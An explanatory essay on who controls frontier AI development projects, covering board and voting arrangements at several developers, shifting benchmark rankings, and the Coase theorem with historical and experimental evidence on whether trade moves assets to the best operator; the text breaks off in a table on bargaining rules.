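# Who gets control of AI development projects, and whether transfers between firms put them in the best hands

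## What is control of an AI project, and what makes an operator capable?

An AI development project is an organised effort to build and run a large AI model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceX's Grok. Control of a project is the power to decide what happens to its models, computers, staff and releases. Control can change hands when one developer buys another, licenses its technology, leases its computers or hires away its leaders. A government can also order or forbid a transfer. An owner who can do little with an asset gains by selling it to someone who can do more with it, which gives economists a general reason to expect good results from voluntary sales. Whether this reasoning holds for AI projects depends on what the buyer gets and on what counts as doing more with it.

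The operator of a project is the firm or body that runs it day to day, whoever owns it. Control rights are the power to decide what the project does. Cash-flow rights are a claim on the money it earns. The same party often has both, but they can be held separately. For example, a pension fund with a few shares in a developer has cash-flow rights but almost no control, while a regulator that can block a release has a control right but no claim on the profits.

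### The parts of control

The most compact part of a project is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, which are stored as a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model and train it further. Copying the file leaves the original with its first holder, so several parties can control the same weights at once.

Research methods are harder to move. A licence can cover the know-how recorded in code and documents, but much of the rest is in the heads of researchers, who can resign. Developers also often rely on computers that belong to someone else. OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments by July 2026, according to a report in The Information that Deutscher (2026) cites in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. A developer that depends this heavily on suppliers has to share some control over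 the pace of its work with them.

Two kinds of decision rights sit above these. One is the right to appoint the board of directors, which can hire and fire the chief executive. The other is the right to decide on training and release, including which model to build, when to stop, and who may use the result. Contracts and company charters can split these rights finely. Microsoft, for example, has a licence to OpenAI's technology but doesn't run the company.

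A transfer may therefore move only some parts. A buyer who gets the weights but not the team owns a product that quickly becomes outdated, since a new leading model appeared every few weeks in the autumn of 2026.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal (say, a board) and an agent (say, a research team) must pick one project from several that look alike at first. Each can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth. The principal can always overrule the agent, but a principal who has learned nothing does better to approve the agent's proposal than to guess, because some of the alternatives are very bad. The agent then has real authority without formal authority.

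Let *E* be the chance that the principal becomes informed and *e* the chance that the agent does. *B* is the principal's profit from her own favourite project, and α is the fraction of *B* she can expect when the agent's favourite goes ahead instead, so a high α means that their interests mostly agree. Her expected payoff is

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B* − the cost of her own effort.

In an invented example with *B* = 100, *E* = 0.2, *e* = 0.8 and α = 0.6, the principal makes an informed choice 20% of the time. In another 64% of cases she approves a proposal that she cannot judge, and in the remaining 16% nobody knows enough to act. The agent therefore effectively makes about three quarters of the decisions that are made. The principal's payoff, before any deduction for effort, is 20 + 38.4 = 58.4.

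The central trade-off in the paper is that closer supervision reduces the agent's initiative. If *E* rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the payoff is 74. But the agent gets its own way only when the principal is uninformed, and the chance of that has dropped from 0.8 to 0.5, so the agent has less reason to look for good projects. If *e* falls to 0.3 as a result, the payoff is 59, and the principal has spent a good deal more time on supervision.

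Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that shift real authority down to subordinates even when formal authority does not change, among them overloaded superiors and decisions too urgent to investigate properly. Both conditions fit AI developers well. Anthropic released two versions of its Fable model within ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, and a part-time director has little chance of checking each one independently.

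Loyalty also matters, but the model leaves it aside except for a footnote on an organisation's desire to keep key personnel. It deserves more weight in an AI firm. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their formal right to dismiss the chief executive, but had to take him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

### Who holds which rights in late 2026

Anthropic separates control from money to an unusual degree. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes two special shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither holding carries economic rights,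 which belong to the owners of Class A shares, with one vote per share, and Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

The co-founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Lichtenberg puts 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, so the seven founders' combined stake would be roughly a tenth. They could give nearly all of it away and keep their majority of the general votes. When Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering on November 18, it was selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before fees. Buyers got cash-flow rights, but Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

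It is less certain how much the trust can do. Its formal power has grown since 2023, when it could elect one of five directors and was due to elect three later, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the listing, objected that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might assemble one. That worry has weakened, since both companies now hold non-voting Class N shares. It is also unclear how well informed the trustees are. In October 2026 they were the head of a health charity, the head of a security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They often attend board meetings, according to Weinberg and Pau (2026),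 in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, but they are outsiders, and they probably learn much of what they know about a new model from the people they oversee.

OpenAI gives a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, both kinds of right. The fullest account of the arrangement comes from a critic, Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that fought the company's original restructuring plan. According to its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the operating company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release even if the release meets the company's own risk thresholds. In October 2025 the foundation held a 26% stake, with a right to more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this right gives the foundation a financial reason to prefer speed,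 even though it is supposed to be able to halt releases. The group also points out that the same people sat on both boards, with one exception. The foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them means very little if they are loyal to the company.

Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI unit, formerly the separate firm xAI, have no outside shareholders of their own. Whoever controls the parent company controls them, and in both cases founders hold shares with extra votes.

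| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Other control rights | Cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Foundation committee can halt releases; a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, up to a third of the board in any year | Foundation (26% in October 2025, before the 2026 funding rounds) and other shareholders |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust (a majority); the co-founders' single share decides the rest | Co-founders' share has 50.1% of general votes | Holders of Class A and Class N shares, including the public, the co-founders, Amazon and Google |
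| Google DeepMind | Shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent, choose Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most Alphabet votes through ten-vote shares | All Alphabet shareholders |
| SpaceX's AI unit | SpaceX shareholders choose SpaceX's board | Elon Musk holds supervoting shares | All SpaceX shareholders |

### Four meanings of "most capable"

People who say a project should go to the most capable operator may mean the firm with the best technology, the safest one, the one that would pay the most, or the one whose control would be best for everybody, and these can be four different firms.

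Technology looks like the easiest to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave these two models and four others tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, which none of the six met. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, despite their similar index scores.

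The 17-point gap was new. The previous models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had tied at 65% in October, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). That round used eleven tasks, from graphic design to planning research, with one attempt at each and no human help. Eleven tasks from one employer are a weak basis for ranking two companies, and the gap may reflect Epoch's kind of work as much as the models. Still, a buyer who looked only at the index would have seen no difference.

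Rankings also change with the subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields where the test's makers expect advanced AI to be most valuable, but calls the model bad at software engineering. Speed and price matter too. Fable 5.2 topped another index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65, but it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, so it is not the best model for work that needs an answer in seconds (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

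Which model scores higher can depend even on the version of the test. Le Recul's French comparison *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) found that a widely repeated 66 to 61 win for Anthropic came from an outdated edition of an independent index. Both models scored 53 on the current edition.

Nor does anyone stay ahead for long. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch's index from OpenAI. By the following autumn the lead was moving within weeks:

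- Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored higher, two days later.
- By October 23 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had drawn level with Astra at 169, with another OpenAI model at 168 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
- On November 9 Fable 5.2 took the lead alone with 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it about a week later.

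On one index, the lead changed outright twice and was tied twice in eleven weeks. A Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, led the Artificial Analysis index in late October (Linford, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests*). Some of this movement is noise. GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch's index rose by three points between Lee's count and the October one, more than the gap that first separated it from Fable 5.1. Epoch now publishes odds as well as scores, and Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, with which it had tied, but a 99% chance against Fable 5.1. The tests can therefore distinguish a clear gap from a small one, but they are much less useful for choosing a permanent owner, because a large takeover can take many months and the buyer that leads at signing may be third by the time the deal closes.

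Benchmarks measure only models that a firm has already built. Judging a transfer requires knowing what the buyer could do with the seller's weights, staff and computers added to its own, and no public test measures that.

Operators are harder to rank on safety than on technology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, reports that Astra caused fewer misaligned outcomes, meaning results its users did not intend, than any other leading model tested. The test used computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, and OpenAI ran all the models in the same generic setup, which makes the comparison fairer. But OpenAI was evaluating its own model. A safe operator must also protect the weights from theft and be willing to delay a profitable release, and a test of the model measures neither.

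The highest bidder is easy to identify after an auction, but its bid depends on both what it expects to earn and how much money it can raise. Deutscher reports that OpenAI received $11 billion in a single instalment in November 2026, in a round that valued the company at $1.25 trillion. A firm with that much access to capital can outbid a more skilful rival. It may also pay extra to remove a competitor, and its customers would bear the cost.

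### Developers A and B

The highest bidder for a project may not be the best operator for society. Suppose developer A holds a project that is worth $60 billion to A and would be worth $100 billion to developer B. These are private values, meaning what control is worth to the party that has it. The project also harms outsiders, by $10 billion if A runs it and by $70 billion if B does. Social value is private value plus the gains to everyone else, minus the harms to them. This example has only harms, so the project's social value is $50 billion under A and $30 billion under B.

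| | A in control | B in control |
|---|---|---|
| Private value | 60 | 100 |
| Harm to outsiders | 10 | 70 |
| Social value | 50 | 30 |

Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both developers better off. At 80, each gains 20. The efficient allocation, meaning the one with the greatest total value, gives B control if we count private value and A control if we count social value. A sale raises private value by 40 and harm by 60, so society loses 20. Society would break even if B's harm were 50, and would gain if it were lower.

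The harm need not be certain. An accident that costs 1,000, with a 1% chance under A and a 7% chance under B, gives the same figures in expectation. In practice, nobody knows such probabilities precisely, and the two developers would no doubt dispute them. B's higher private value also does not show that B is the better engineer, since B might just have more customers and cheaper computers.

The example also treats A as a single seller who receives the sale price. Anthropic's trustees, who choose most of its board, would get nothing from a sale at 80, so they would lack the usual reason to agree to one.

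Once B has bought the project, B keeps everything the project earns. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes this as a textbook solution to the problem of delegating work. If the person who runs a project buys it for a lump sum, that person will choose the most productive action, provided they are neutral about risk and rich enough to pay. But "productive" here covers only the returns that the buyer collects. B has a financial reason to turn 100 into 110, but none to reduce the 70.

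## When does bargaining put a project in the best hands?

A sale from developer A to developer B raises private value by 40, so the two firms have a reason to find each other and agree on a price. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase made the general case for expecting such deals. He was writing about businesses that harm their neighbours, such as a factory whose smoke drifts next door. He argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the arrangement that produces the most value, and that they will reach the same arrangement whoever holds the legal rights at the start. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, calls these the efficiency and invariance claims. Together they make up the Coase theorem, which the economist George Stigler named in a 1966 textbook.

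### Cattle and crops

Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's unfenced land. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three steers destroy six. At $1 a ton, the third steer costs the farmer $3.

If the rancher must pay for the damage, he adds the third steer only if it earns him more than $3 after his other costs. If the law instead lets cattle roam free, the farmer will offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and a rancher who insists on the third steer gives up that money. The steer therefore costs him $3 under either rule. He keeps it if it would earn $4 but not if it would earn $2, and the law affects only who pays whom.

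Bargaining can also end with nobody using an asset. In another of Coase's cases, a farmer makes $2 from land where a rancher's cattle do $3 of damage, and the rancher has to pay for the damage. The rancher would rather pay the farmer anything under $3 to leave the land unplanted, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. By the same reasoning, one AI developer might pay another to close a project.

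### The proof with A and B

This example leaves aside the harm to outsiders for now. If A values the project at $60 billion and sells it to B, who values it at $100 billion, for a price of *p* billion dollars in between, A gains *p* − 60 and B gains 100 − *p*, which add up to $40 billion whatever the price. The two firms miss out on that gain as long as A keeps the project, so if bargaining is free and both understand their interests, they have no reason to leave it with A.

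If B has the project from the start, A would pay at most 60 for it and B would refuse anything under 100, so they don't trade. B ends up in control whichever firm starts with the project, which is the invariance claim. B is also the firm that values control more, which is the efficiency claim.

| First holder | Trade | Final controller | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sale at 80 | B | 80 | 20 |
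| B | None | B | 0 | 100 |

The first allocation still matters to A, which is $80 billion richer in the top row. Firms may therefore fight hard over rights even when the outcome doesn't affect who ends up running the project.

A firm can also license a model instead of selling the project, since two firms can use copies of the same weights. Suppose A and B could both run the model for partly different customers, with A earning 40 and B earning 75. The total is 115, more than the 100 B could earn alone. If A starts with the project, licensing it to B costs A 20 in lost earnings and gives B 75, so any fee between 20 and 75 suits both. If B starts with it, sharing costs B 25 and gives A 40, so the fee falls between 25 and 40. Either way, both firms end up with the model. The theorem predicts that the parties will choose the best arrangement open to them, whether or not it is a sale.

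Invariance needs stronger assumptions than efficiency. In the version of the theorem that Medema considers logically valid, efficiency requires rational parties and costless transactions. For the final result to be the same under every first allocation, two more things must hold. Roughly, growing richer must not change how much a party values the thing being traded, and a lack of money must not stop anyone from bidding as much as they value it. Suppose a nonprofit would refuse $120 billion for a project because it distrusts every possible buyer, but could raise only $5 billion to buy the same project. Whether the nonprofit or B starts with the project, the starting owner keeps it. Both results are efficient because no further trade can make both sides better off, but they leave different parties in control.

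### What has to be true of an AI project

The theorem's conditions are demanding. *Experimental Tests of the Coase Theorem with Large Bargaining Groups* (Hoffman and Spitzer, 1986) identifies many that are implicit in Coase's argument, including that there are only two bargainers, that they know each other's profits perfectly, that courts are free and that there are no transaction costs. AI projects meet some of these conditions much better than others.

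**Clear and transferable rights.** Coase stressed that people cannot trade a right until they know who has it. A developer usually owns its weights and holds contracts for its computers, but it doesn't own its researchers. Suppose the project would be worth only 50 to B if A's team resigned. If both firms expect that, no price will suit both, because the project is worth 60 to A. Other parties may also have a veto. For example, a supplier that leases computers to A may have to agree before B can take over the lease.

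**Shared knowledge of values.** A who wrongly believes that B would pay 120 may hold out for 110 and lose the sale.

**Enforceable terms.** B often offers A a promise as well as cash, such as a promise to keep a safety team or to pay A later out of earnings. If no court could check whether B kept the promise, A will give it little weight, and the cash alone may be too little to persuade A to sell.

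**No effect on outsiders.** In the earlier example, the sale to B made the two firms 40 better off and everybody else 60 worse off. If the outsiders could join the negotiation for free, they could pay the firms, say, 50 to call off the sale, and everyone would be better off than with the sale. Millions of people cannot organise such an offer, so the bargain between A and B maximises only private value.

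Bargaining may not move a project to the firm that would run it best if that firm can't raise the money. If B can find only 50 in cash, A will refuse to sell, even though B would make more of the project. B could also offer A a 20% share of the project's earnings, which is worth 20 if B earns the full 100. A would then receive 70 and B would keep 30. But B would keep only 80 cents of each extra dollar it earned, so it would have less reason to run the project well, and A would have to trust B's accounts. Very few buyers could afford a developer as highly valued as OpenAI.

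A deal is more likely when few parties are involved, because the gain of 40 has to satisfy everyone whose consent is needed. If five parties can each veto the deal and each holds out for 10, their demands add up to 50 and the deal fails. New parties can also appear. Medema describes an old objection to the theorem, that paying people to stop doing something attracts others who want to be paid too. Defenders replied that this happens only if anyone can acquire the right in question without buying it from a current holder. Paying landowners around an airport doesn't create this problem, because every plot already has an owner. In AI development, a firm that pays a rival to close may soon have another rival to pay, because researchers with enough backing can leave and found a new company.

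The proof treats the values 60 and 100 as fixed, so it assumes that A and B can complete a deal before the technical lead changes. The lead changes so often that both values may be out of date by the time A and B have agreed and won approval, and A may even have become the better operator.

### Coase's own view

Coase called the assumption of costless transactions "very unrealistic". A buyer must find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Owners will rearrange their rights only when the gain exceeds these costs. If moving the project from A to B would use up 45 in fees, delay and lost staff, the gain of 40 is too small to justify the move, and A keeps the project. B would also have kept it if B had held it first. Whoever made the first allocation has therefore effectively chosen the operator, and choosing A loses the 40 that B would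 have added.

According to Medema, the costless bargain takes up only 14 of the article's 44 pages. Coase used it to attack the followers of Arthur Pigou, an economist who favoured taxes on harmful activities. Their theory assumed a world without transaction costs, but in that world the parties could settle the matter themselves and nobody would need the tax. Most of the article is about the real world, where markets, firms and governments are all costly ways of organising things and doing nothing may sometimes be best. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) described the theorem as a "stepping stone" towards studying economies with positive transaction costs.

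Firms are one alternative to the market. A landowner with a large estate can change how each field is used without bargaining with anybody, and a company with several AI teams can likewise order computers moved between them. This saves on contracts, but large organisations have administrative costs of their own. Coase thought a government could sometimes do better than either markets or firms because it can order a change, but it faces less competition than a firm and has less reason to keep its costs down.

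Medema reports that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the theorem a tautology as early as 1968. The charge has some force, because if economists count every obstacle to a deal as a transaction cost, no failed deal can prove the theorem wrong. They can still measure how large the obstacles are in practice and how long trade takes to correct a bad initial allocation.

### Land in Georgia

The longest test comes from the US state of Georgia. In the first third of the 19th century, Georgia gave almost three quarters of its land to white settlers in eight lotteries, as the authorities evicted the Creek and Cherokee peoples. Two corruption scandals had discredited earlier methods of handing out land, and a lottery was hard to rig. Before each draw, surveyors divided the area into equal parcels, ranging from 40 to 490 acres depending on the area. Some sizes suited the land badly. For instance,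 the surveyors drew 490-acre parcels in the southeast to compensate for swamp, but used the same size on much better land to the west. Winners could sell immediately, and the state published their names and addresses, which helped buyers find them.

In *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2012) measured how long the surveyors' choice of parcel sizes continued to affect farm sizes. Because surveyors may have chosen large parcels where large farms made sense anyway, Bleakley and Ferrie compared the lottery area with counties up to 200 kilometres outside it. They assigned each outside county the parcel size of the nearest lottery land, although no surveyor had used it there. If soil and climate explained farm sizes, these imaginary parcels should predict farm sizes outside the lottery area about as well as the real parcels did inside it.

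The original parcel sizes persisted almost fully for 50 to 80 years, and their effect took about 150 years to disappear. In 1850, each extra acre in the original parcel was associated with about one extra acre in the average farm, beyond the pattern outside the area. The effect was still close to one acre in 1880, but it had fallen to about half an acre by 1900 and to nothing by the middle of the 20th century.

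Bleakley and Ferrie also estimated that the bad first allocation reduced land values by roughly 20% in the late 19th century. They used farm sizes in the outside counties as a guide to the best size, then related each county's land values to the square of its gap from that size, because a large gap should reduce values disproportionately more than a small one. Different versions of the calculation give losses from 11% to 22%, and all of them assume that farms in the outside counties were near the best size. The farm-size result for 1860 also loses statistical significance when the comparison is restricted to counties within 100 kilometres, though the later results hold up better.

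Whole parcels of land in Georgia changed owners quickly. Bleakley and Ferrie cite an estimate from four counties that only 12% of landowners had won the parcel they occupied. But it was very difficult to change the size of farms through the market.

Holdouts were part of the trouble. A farmer who needed four adjoining parcels had to buy out three neighbours, and any of them could threaten to block the plan to get an outsized share of the gain. Small adjustments ran into a different problem. Suppose two neighbouring farms are each 10 acres too small, and the loss from being the wrong size is the square of the error, or 100 for each farm. If one farmer buys 10 acres from the other, the buyer's loss falls from 100 to zero, but the seller is now 20 acres short and his loss rises from 100 to 400. The seller's extra loss of 300 is more than the buyer's gain of 100, so no price would suit both.

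Alabama and Florida also had rectangular grids, but they sold land gradually, as buyers came forward. Bleakley and Ferrie got similar results when they dropped either state from the comparison. They conclude that the main problem in Georgia was giving every parcel an owner at once, rather than the grid. Settlers in Georgia were surrounded by other owners from the first day, so they couldn't expand onto unclaimed land as settlers in Alabama could.

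Two other studies of American land found similar results. Smith (2026), in *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States*, used a checkerboard formula that had put some land into more concentrated ownership more or less by chance. The early concentration still reduces land values by 4.5% and fixed capital, such as buildings, by 23%. These effects are between 23% and 64% as large as they once were, so trade has corrected much, but not all, of the original problem in 150 years.

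Correction can be much faster when one legal barrier causes most of the cost of making deals. In Palm Springs, California, the federal government had divided land in a checkerboard between the Agua Caliente tribe and a non-Indian owner. Akee's *Checkerboards and Coase* compares the two sets of blocks, whose land was of equal quality. Restrictions on selling, mortgaging and leasing the tribe's land kept it nearly empty of housing, while the neighboring blocks filled with homes. After the government relaxed the restrictions in 1959, the number of homes and property values on the tribe's blocks caught up. Because the land had not changed, this is strong evidence that the cost of making deals had caused the gap.

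### Mobile-phone licences

Licences to run a mobile-phone network resemble AI projects more closely than farmland does, because each one gave control of a technically demanding business that relatively few firms could run well. They are also linked to the theorem's origins, since Coase first worked out his argument in a 1959 article on radio frequencies. He recommended that the US government create property rights in frequencies and let the market move them to whoever valued them most.

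The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American airwaves, decided in 1981 to divide the mobile frequencies in each area between two carriers. One licence would go to a telephone company with wires in the ground and the other to a firm without them, according to RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*. The FCC later used lotteries to choose licence holders, except in the thirty largest metropolitan areas, according to a court opinion by Judge Cobb. Anyone who could complete an application had a chance of winning a valuable licence. By November 1985 boxes of applications lined the hallways of the FCC's headquarters, and the agency was looking for somewhere to store thousands more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The FCC voted to speed up cellular licensing* (1985).

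Many lottery winners were speculators who had no plan to run a network and were free to resell their licences. Phone companies had to track them down and buy the licences. One partnership won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to Southwestern Bell for about $41 million. Trade moved licences to real operators, as the theorem predicts, but it took years of deals. The lotteries had also scattered small local licences among many owners, which delayed nationwide service. Hazlett (1995), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, notes that auctions replaced lotteries only in 1993, more than three decades after Coase's proposal.

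Customers don't seem to have paid more because a carrier had bought its licence. In an analysis published by the FCC, prices were on average 5% lower one year after a licence sale than one year before it. In New York and Los Angeles, where one of the two licences changed hands in 1990, the new owner charged the same as its rival or less from 1991 to 1994, although the rival had received its licence for free. Both cities were among the thirty largest areas, so their licences had not come from a lottery. The figures are also a poor measure of the harm from the delay, which left people with no service, or a poor one, while the deals went on.

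### Bargaining in the laboratory

Real-world bargaining faces many obstacles at once, but an experimenter can remove most of them and see whether people then find the efficient deal. Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer did this in 1982. They had small groups, mostly pairs, pick one of several outcomes that paid each person different amounts. A coin toss gave one participant the right to choose alone, but the others could offer that person a share of their winnings to choose differently. The experimenters enforced any agreement.

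The participants chose the outcome with the highest total payment about nine times in ten, which is good support for the efficiency claim, but they did not divide the money as the theory predicted. In one version, the winner of a coin toss could take $12 without anyone's agreement, while the best joint outcome paid $14 in total. Pairs usually chose the $14 and split it equally, so the winner left with $7 instead of at least $12. Winners apparently felt that they ought to share a right they had won by luck. Hoffman and Spitzer's later experiments with larger groups also produced mostly efficient agreements, so a few extra parties need not prevent an efficient agreement when everyone knows the payoffs and the contract is certain to hold.

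Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, got a much less favourable result with coffee mugs. They gave mugs to a random half of the participants and then opened a market. About half of the mugs should have started with people who liked them less than a typical buyer did, and those mugs should have been sold. In one experiment with 22 mugs, they expected 11 sales, but each of the four rounds of trading produced between one and four.

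The market rules don't explain the shortage of mug trades, because when people traded tokens under the same kind of rules, each token with a cash value the experimenters had set for its holder, they made about as many trades as predicted. Mug owners wanted much more than buyers would pay. In one experiment, the median seller asked for $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the gap to an "endowment effect", meaning that people value a thing more once they own it. If they are right, a first allocation can last even when trading is nearly free, because it changes what the parties want.

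Charlie Plott and Kathryn Zeiler offered a more mundane explanation. According to *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, a discussion of their work, participants may have misunderstood the procedure for stating their values. Someone used to haggling might ask for more than the lowest price they would accept, even when the rules make this pointless. The difference matters for company sales because good advice would correct a misunderstanding but might not weaken an attachment.

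### Which of these resembles the AI market?

The mug results are probably the worst guide to corporate sales. A corporate buyer or seller has bankers and lawyers to explain the procedure, and most shareholders hold their shares for the money, as the participants held their tokens. Founders are a partial exception, because they may want far more for a company than any buyer would offer, and in some developers their votes can block a sale. Asking for that much need not be a mistake. If A's founders care about running the project themselves, economists would count this as part of its private value to A, and 60 may be too low.

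Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments with pairs are closer to the AI case in the number of parties, since only a handful of firms could take over a leading AI project and they all know one another. But the participants had a table of payoffs and an experimenter to enforce the contract. AI developers have no table showing what a project is worth to a rival, and no judge who can reliably tell whether a buyer has kept a promise about research. The experiments therefore show what advisers and a small number of parties could achieve with good information and good contracts.

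The phone licences seem the best comparison for the sale of a whole project. Each licence was a complete asset, the serious buyers were few and commercially experienced, and most of the licences ended up with them. A sale between two AI developers should be quicker than the long process of buying up lottery licences, because the seller is already in the business and easy to find. It may also be harder, because a project, unlike a licence, has staff who could resign.

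The Georgia evidence is more relevant when the best operator would need parts from several owners, such as one firm's weights, another's computers and a third's researchers. Each owner could then hold out, as the farmers could. A few large companies would be unlikely to take 150 years to recombine the parts, since they can find one another and pay for lawyers. But the Georgia evidence suggests that recombining parts is much slower than selling a complete unit, even in an active market.

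In AI, even a delay of a year or two can waste much of the gain from a transfer. Suppose B's advantage is worth 40 in total, earned evenly over the two years before other firms catch up. A transfer that takes six months captures 30, and one that takes 18 months captures only 10, before costs. A lead in model quality can disappear in weeks, while cheap electricity, a large stock of chips or millions of loyal customers may last for years. Trade is therefore much more likely to move a project to a firm with durable advantages like these than to whichever firm has the best model when talks begin.

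## What if buyer and seller know different things?

A and B can agree on a price between 60 and 100 only if they find out that such a price would suit them both. The Coase theorem assumes they know this. In a real negotiation, each firm knows its own figure and has to guess the other's, so each has a reason to bluff. A asks for more than 60 because B might pay it, and B offers less than 100. If both hold out for too much, they lose a sale that would have made them $40 billion better off in total.

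Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can completely solve this problem. They considered one seller, one buyer and one object. Each side knows its own value, treats the other's as a random draw, and cares only about its average gain in money. They looked for rules that meet four conditions:

- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and never otherwise.
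- Each side does best by acting on its true value.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its value.
- No outsider puts in money.

If the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance whether a sale is worthwhile, no rules meet all four conditions. The proof covers every kind of bargaining, because every bargaining game has an equivalent scheme in which both sides report their values to a coordinator, who then applies the strategies they would have used themselves.

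### Why honesty costs money

Suppose a coordinator asks A and B for their values and orders a sale if B's is higher. If B's price depended on its own report, B would understate its value. The coordinator instead charges B the lowest value B could have reported and still won, which is A's value, and pays A the highest value A could have reported and still sold, which is B's value. Neither firm can then gain by lying. But if A's value is 60 and B's is 100, B pays 60 and A receives 100, which leaves the coordinator 40 short. The shortfall arises because the sale creates a total gain of 40, while these prices give each firm a gain of 40.

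The coordinator could try to recover the money through entry fees. But a buyer who places a very low value on the project would refuse to pay one, and so would a seller who places a very high value on it, since that seller will probably keep the project anyway. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other system of payments avoids the shortfall.

The overlap matters because a fixed price can solve the problem without it. If everyone knows that A's value is between 40 and 60 and B's is between 80 and 100, a fixed price of 70 always works. A fixed price can also work in special cases with overlap. If A's value must be either 10 or 40 and B's either 0 or 30, a price of 20 produces a sale exactly when B's value is higher than A's. But this solution fails if every value in between is even slightly possible.

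### Sealed offers

In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $100 billion. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a simple rule in which both sides submit a sealed price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise, the seller keeps the object.

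In the equilibrium where both prices are linear functions of value, a seller with value *s* asks for (2/3)*s* + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers (2/3)*b* + 1/12, with all amounts measured as fractions of 100 billion. If A values the project at 60 billion, it asks for 65 billion. B's offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between about 8 and 75 billion. If A raised its price to 66 billion, it would lose a profit of about 5 billion whenever B offered between 65 and 66 billion. Whenever B offered between 66 and 75 billion, A would gain half a billion, because the sale price is the average of the two bids. B's offer is about ten times as likely to fall in the second range, so the expected gain and loss roughly cancel.

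A sale happens only when (2/3)*b* + 1/12 is at least (2/3)*s* + 1/4, so *b* must exceed *s* by at least 1/4. If A's value is 60 and B's is 100, A asks for 65, B offers 75, and they trade at 70. If B's value is only 80, B offers about 62 and the sale fails, although it would have produced a gain of 20.

If every worthwhile sale went through, the average gain would be 1/6, counting the cases with no sale as zero. Sealed offers produce 9/64, or about 84% of that. They miss 44% of the worthwhile sales, but those are the ones with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rules for voluntary trade could do better in this example without outside money. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average, which equals the entire average gain from those sales.

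| Rule | When a sale happens | Chance of a sale | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
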